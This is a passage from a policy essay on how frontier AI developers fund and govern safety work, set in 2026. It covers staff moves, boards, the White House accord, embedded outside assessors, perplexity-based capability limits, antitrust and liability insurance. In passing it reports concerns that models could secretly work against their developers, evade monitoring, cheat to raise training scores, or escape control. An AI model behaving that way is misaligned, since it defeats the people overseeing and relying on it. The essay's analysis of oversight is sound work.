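Anthropic's staff moves combine the two approaches by making safety the main job of people who know how the models are built. Together, the two groups total at least 125 people, more than the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at the company in March. That count was probably too low, so the moves may not double the real number. Still, they are among the few reorganisations at a frontier developer with a documented effect on safety resources. Many of those people came from reinforcement learning and pretraining, so the moves also took staff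 away from capability teams.

A developer would probably do best with a central safety team that controls its own compute and can report to the board, plus people with safety duties inside the teams that build models. The central team should be able to see how much safety work the other teams do. Otherwise, managers could double-count safety work or not do it at all.

### Boards and trustees

In principle, a board can protect a safety budget from the chief executive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The agreement is stronger than an ordinary internal rule because a public official has a record of it and some power to enforce it. But the power to halt a dangerous release doesn't guarantee the safety teams any money.

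OpenAI's history shows how a board can lose a dispute with its chief executive. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Although the dispute wasn't about a safety budget, directors who want to protect one can likewise overrule the chief executive only if staff and investors will accept the decision.

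Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who can choose some of the company's directors, provides some of the oversight. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from other developers, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers make it harder for executives to use competition as an excuse unchallenged. But there is no documented case of the trust overruling them, so nobody knows how it would act in a serious dispute.

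Employees may be just as important, because they can see breaches that outsiders can't. Anthropic shares complete risk reports with much of its staff and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy. An outside organisation checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The public learned about the missing compute at OpenAI because people close to the team talked to a journalist. A developer that wants others to believe its commitments should therefore protect staff who report breaches, and should not make employees sign agreements that prevent reporting.

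### What makes a commitment costly to abandon

Legal liability probably helps most. Even techtrenches.dev, which scorns Anthropic's announcement, accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The October lawsuits suggest that an unkept pledge can hurt a company years later, although OpenAI has not yet paid anything for this one. The threat of liability could also discourage companies from making precise promises.

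Bad publicity alone seems to be a weaker constraint. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in its share sale the same month as the declaration.

Reputation may have more effect on hiring. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, a developer that drops a popular commitment could lose researchers it can't easily replace. Amodei gives no figures, and a company has good reason to exaggerate this effect.

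A commitment also needs a number that outsiders can check. OpenAI's 20% pledge came with no yearly minimum and no published accounts, so OpenAI could fall short without anyone being able to prove it. Moving staff or building separate computing clusters is more convincing than announcing a percentage, because those changes take time and money to reverse. A developer that only reserves chips for safety can give them to another team the same day.

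A developer could make a stronger pledge that its safety teams will use at least 15% of research compute every quarter, under a published definition of safety work. It would report the figure within 30 days and have an outside auditor check it. Any cut would need a board vote, which the company would have to publish. Even if the audited figure were 6 percentage points too high, about the error Dean and Larsen hope for, the real share would still be above Anthropic's in July. The directors could still vote to cut the share before a big launch, but staff, customers and investors would find out.

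## Can agreements and laws impose the same costs on every developer?

A developer that spends two weeks testing a finished model loses customers to its rivals only if those rivals don't have to wait too. If every developer has to wait, each gives up some revenue, but none falls behind the others.

A common rule has to cover every serious rival, because a company outside it gains from everyone else's delay. Someone has to be able to check compliance. Breaking the rule also has to cost more on average than it brings in, counting the cheats who are never caught. Skipping the two-week wait in the earlier example was worth up to $100 million, so a regulator that catches half of all cheats would have to fine each one it catches more than $200 million. No agreement or law now in force clearly meets all three conditions, though the European Union's rules come closest.

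### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

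1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

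The accord sets no penalties, no minimum spending and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a $40,000 outside assessment and a five-person internal team, which would cost about $5 million a year at the pay assumed earlier.

The accord also does not cover every developer. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

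Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start". The accord's text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

The accord may already have had one practical effect. In November, OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

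### Assessors inside the companies

Any agreement on safety spending or speed would need someone who can read a developer's internal records. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The two companies then offered quite different terms.

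| Assessor | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Broad risk assessment by six staff | Its findings, without approval, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
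| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff can use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study of models' internal activity during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

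METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

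The assessors at OpenAI have no access to the staff's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the kind of check an agreement between rivals would depend on.

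OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But the terms are already in dispute. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a specific request OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

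Redactions can limit what readers are able to judge, even when investigators have good access. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

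The assessors also differ in who pays them. METR relies mostly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model usage from them. Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate but refuses work in which its pay depends on the result, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). An evaluator that sells its services has a reason to keep its clients happy even if no single fee depends on a finding. METR's funding arrangement avoids most of this problem, but it would need much larger donations to cover every developer.

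The assessments are small because few people are qualified to do them and developers are reluctant to reveal their secrets, not because of money. At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for an outside evaluator, Apollo's six people would cost about $510,000 for four months. OpenAI spent that much in under five minutes, on average, in the first quarter of 2026. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details.

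### A shared limit on how capable models may become

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no developer pass a limit without showing that it has adequate safeguards. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two complain that the company paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, a problem that a common rule should solve.

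They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a text during the first stage of training. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. A value of 0.9 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of *e*^−0.9, or about 41%, on average (using the geometric mean). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the value fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He argues that ordinary benchmarks saturate within a few years while this measure stays informative.

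Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this value. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
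| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and embedded auditors.

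Comparing companies' models is also hard because each company splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, the model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.9, while the one that splits it into 900 has 1.0. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises this problem but still considers the measure highly useful. Developers could correct for the difference by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a shared test text that nobody had trained on.

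Kaplan's objection to a single perplexity limit seems right, though both companies may also have considered which measures would constrain a rival first. The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

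### Limits on research compute and waiting times

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used, would have the government control how companies use their chips. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* requires developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave about 5% for capability research.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for training, research and internal work, including about 4% of the total for safety. This limit would require it to cut the other 62% to 5%, while the share for customers would at least double. But because the limit is a share, it loosens as companies buy more chips. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year, 5% of it in two years would be more than the 62% is today. A lasting limit would need to be an absolute cap or a share that keeps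 falling.

To discourage relabelling, the plan would require developers to publish the code and results from the compute they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability work would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor, so auditors wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the newest models if publishing the code would reveal trade secrets. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

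Under another of its options, developers could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days. The wait Amodei proposes for all developers is four to six times as long, which is some evidence that competition limits what the company does voluntarily. But proposing a law that may never pass commits him to little, so he may be less willing to wait than the proposal suggests.

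The AI Futures Project's preferred system, which would take longer to build, has independent assessors estimate each company's risk. The government might then allow a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. With three companies over 18 months, that adds up to a 42% chance of catastrophe, close to the 40% the group thinks achievable if the United States acts alone. But if slowing down extended the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a 60% chance. A regulator aiming for 40% would have to lower the limit to about 0.6%. Nobody can measure such risks precisely enough to distinguish 0.6% from 1%.

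All these plans would bind only American companies, at least at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, longer than the current lead, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. If that's right, a domestic rule could pause American development for perhaps a year before China caught up. Longer delays would need China's agreement, and Amodei expects a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder to negotiate than a ban on narrow uses such as biological weapons.

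### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI developers to delay better models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, but the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

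Companies have much more freedom to share safety tests or write technical standards, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement by themselves, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies coordinated. They would also have to show what the delay cost them. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to stop their companies from sharing plans with rivals, and the regular meetings promised in the White House accord have no special legal protection. The president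 can tell federal officials not to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue unless Congress took away their right to do so.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which would let developers compare unreleased models and agree on waiting times without fear of a lawsuit. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. The usual argument against an exemption is that companies could use safety meetings to protect their profits, for instance by jointly delaying a cheaper model. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

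Antitrust guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, but a speed limit on AI development deliberately restricts what customers can buy. A law that sets the limit directly would be safer than an exemption that lets the companies set it, because they would be following a government rule rather than an agreement among themselves.

### What the law already requires

Three laws matter most for frontier developers. They require work that costs money, but none of them sets a minimum safety budget.

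| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Model duties began in August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's |
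| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models above the compute threshold must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

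A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter generally requires outside evaluation unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to comply with the act.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, so releasing one a month before its safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law. But each company writes its own framework and can limit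 what it has to follow by promising little. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers. The state's legislature had originally approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million.

The American fines are far too small to stop a company from skipping a two-week test when $100 million is at stake. Even if the state caught every offender, a $1 million fine would be only 1% of that amount. Under the EU's much higher maximum, a developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion could pay up to $900 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount were above 11%. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Nobody yet knows how willing the Commission will be to use these powers against a major American developer.

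The compute thresholds may also be out of date. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, some of them far less. California requires a report on each new frontier model, but unless it counts compute differently, most of these models wouldn't need one. Anthropic would still be covered as a developer if it had trained even one larger model. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of these models. A law based on models' measured abilities would avoid this problem but would need reliable tests.

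No federal law fills these gaps. In June, Trump ordered a review of new models before release, but it is voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for compulsory outside testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

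### Do compliance costs favour large companies?

Official estimates are little help in working out what frontier developers spend on compliance. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate was for products worth around €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, and it doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. There appears to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a frontier developer.

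If compliance takes five full-time staff, it costs about $5.2 million a year at the pay assumed earlier. That is about 1% of revenue for a company that has just passed California's $500 million threshold. For Anthropic, at its revenue in the first half of 2026, it would be less than 0.02%. Fixed compliance costs therefore favour large companies. But 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of the market, and companies below the threshold are exempt from most of the duties.

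The EU's threshold depends on compute alone, so it could apply to a company with a large model and few sales. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. If it sold a model above the threshold in Europe, employing the same five people would cost a little over 1% of its yearly spending. Expert trials would cost more. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for shared tests, as the UK already does with AISI's free evaluation software.

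Unlike the cost of paperwork, the cost of a two-week delay is roughly proportional to the sales a company would have made, so a small developer loses less money than a large one. The small developer may still suffer more if it is about to run out of cash. Regulators who want to avoid protecting incumbents should therefore worry more about long forms and repeated audits than about a short compulsory wait.

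### Liability and insurance

Governments can also make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose how to prevent it. This doesn't require a regulator who knows the right amount of testing, because a company expects to pay less if it is careful.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to new products, including software, from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was negligent, and courts can presume a defect or its cause when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. American cases still depend mostly on older laws. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control.

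Insurance can turn the cost of a possible future lawsuit into a yearly premium. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, a premium that just covers the insurer's expected claims is $10 million. If $3 million of testing halves the risk, the premium should fall by $5 million, so the developer gains $2 million by testing. But if the insurer can't tell whether the testing works and charges $10 million either way, testing doesn't reduce the developer's premium. The developer then has less reason to test than if it were uninsured and had to bear the loss itself.

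Insurers find AI risk hard to price because they usually set premiums from years of past claims, and a model released this month has almost none. AI failures can also affect many customers at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same faulty model, it may instead face a 1% chance of paying out $1 billion. Some insurers have responded by leaving the market. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

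Liability and insurance work poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a developer. A hospital that is hacked may never find out which model the hacker used, particularly if the hacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer. If victims can prove their case only a third of the time, a developer expects to pay for a third of the damage.

Agreements and laws most clearly fail to impose the same costs on every developer when the harm is catastrophic. If a law required $1 billion of insurance and a disaster did $700 billion of damage, the insurance would cover about 0.14% of the damage. Few developers could pay the rest, and a disaster that destroyed the legal system would leave no court to order payment.

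*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* nevertheless argues that insurance could reduce catastrophic risks more than the everyday ones that companies already try to prevent. Its author doesn't expect this to happen without government help. The paper suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and encouraging them to set up a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). A developer couldn't meet the requirement by using an insurer that it alone owned, since that wouldn't transfer any risk to anyone else.

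A mutual insurer would give rivals a direct reason to check each other's safety work. If three developers shared a $900 million claim equally, each would pay $300 million, including the two that did nothing wrong. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. When an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

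But equal sharing means that the company that caused the accident pays only a third of the cost. The mutual would have to inspect its members and charge the careless ones more, and with so few members, the careless ones might have enough votes to prevent this. It would also need access to trade secrets that developers now hide even from their chosen assessors. A mutual could probably give developers a good reason to prevent accidents costing a few billion dollars. But it couldn't collect enough from three or four companies to pay for a disaster costing hundreds of billions, so governments would still need the power to block a model that might cause one.
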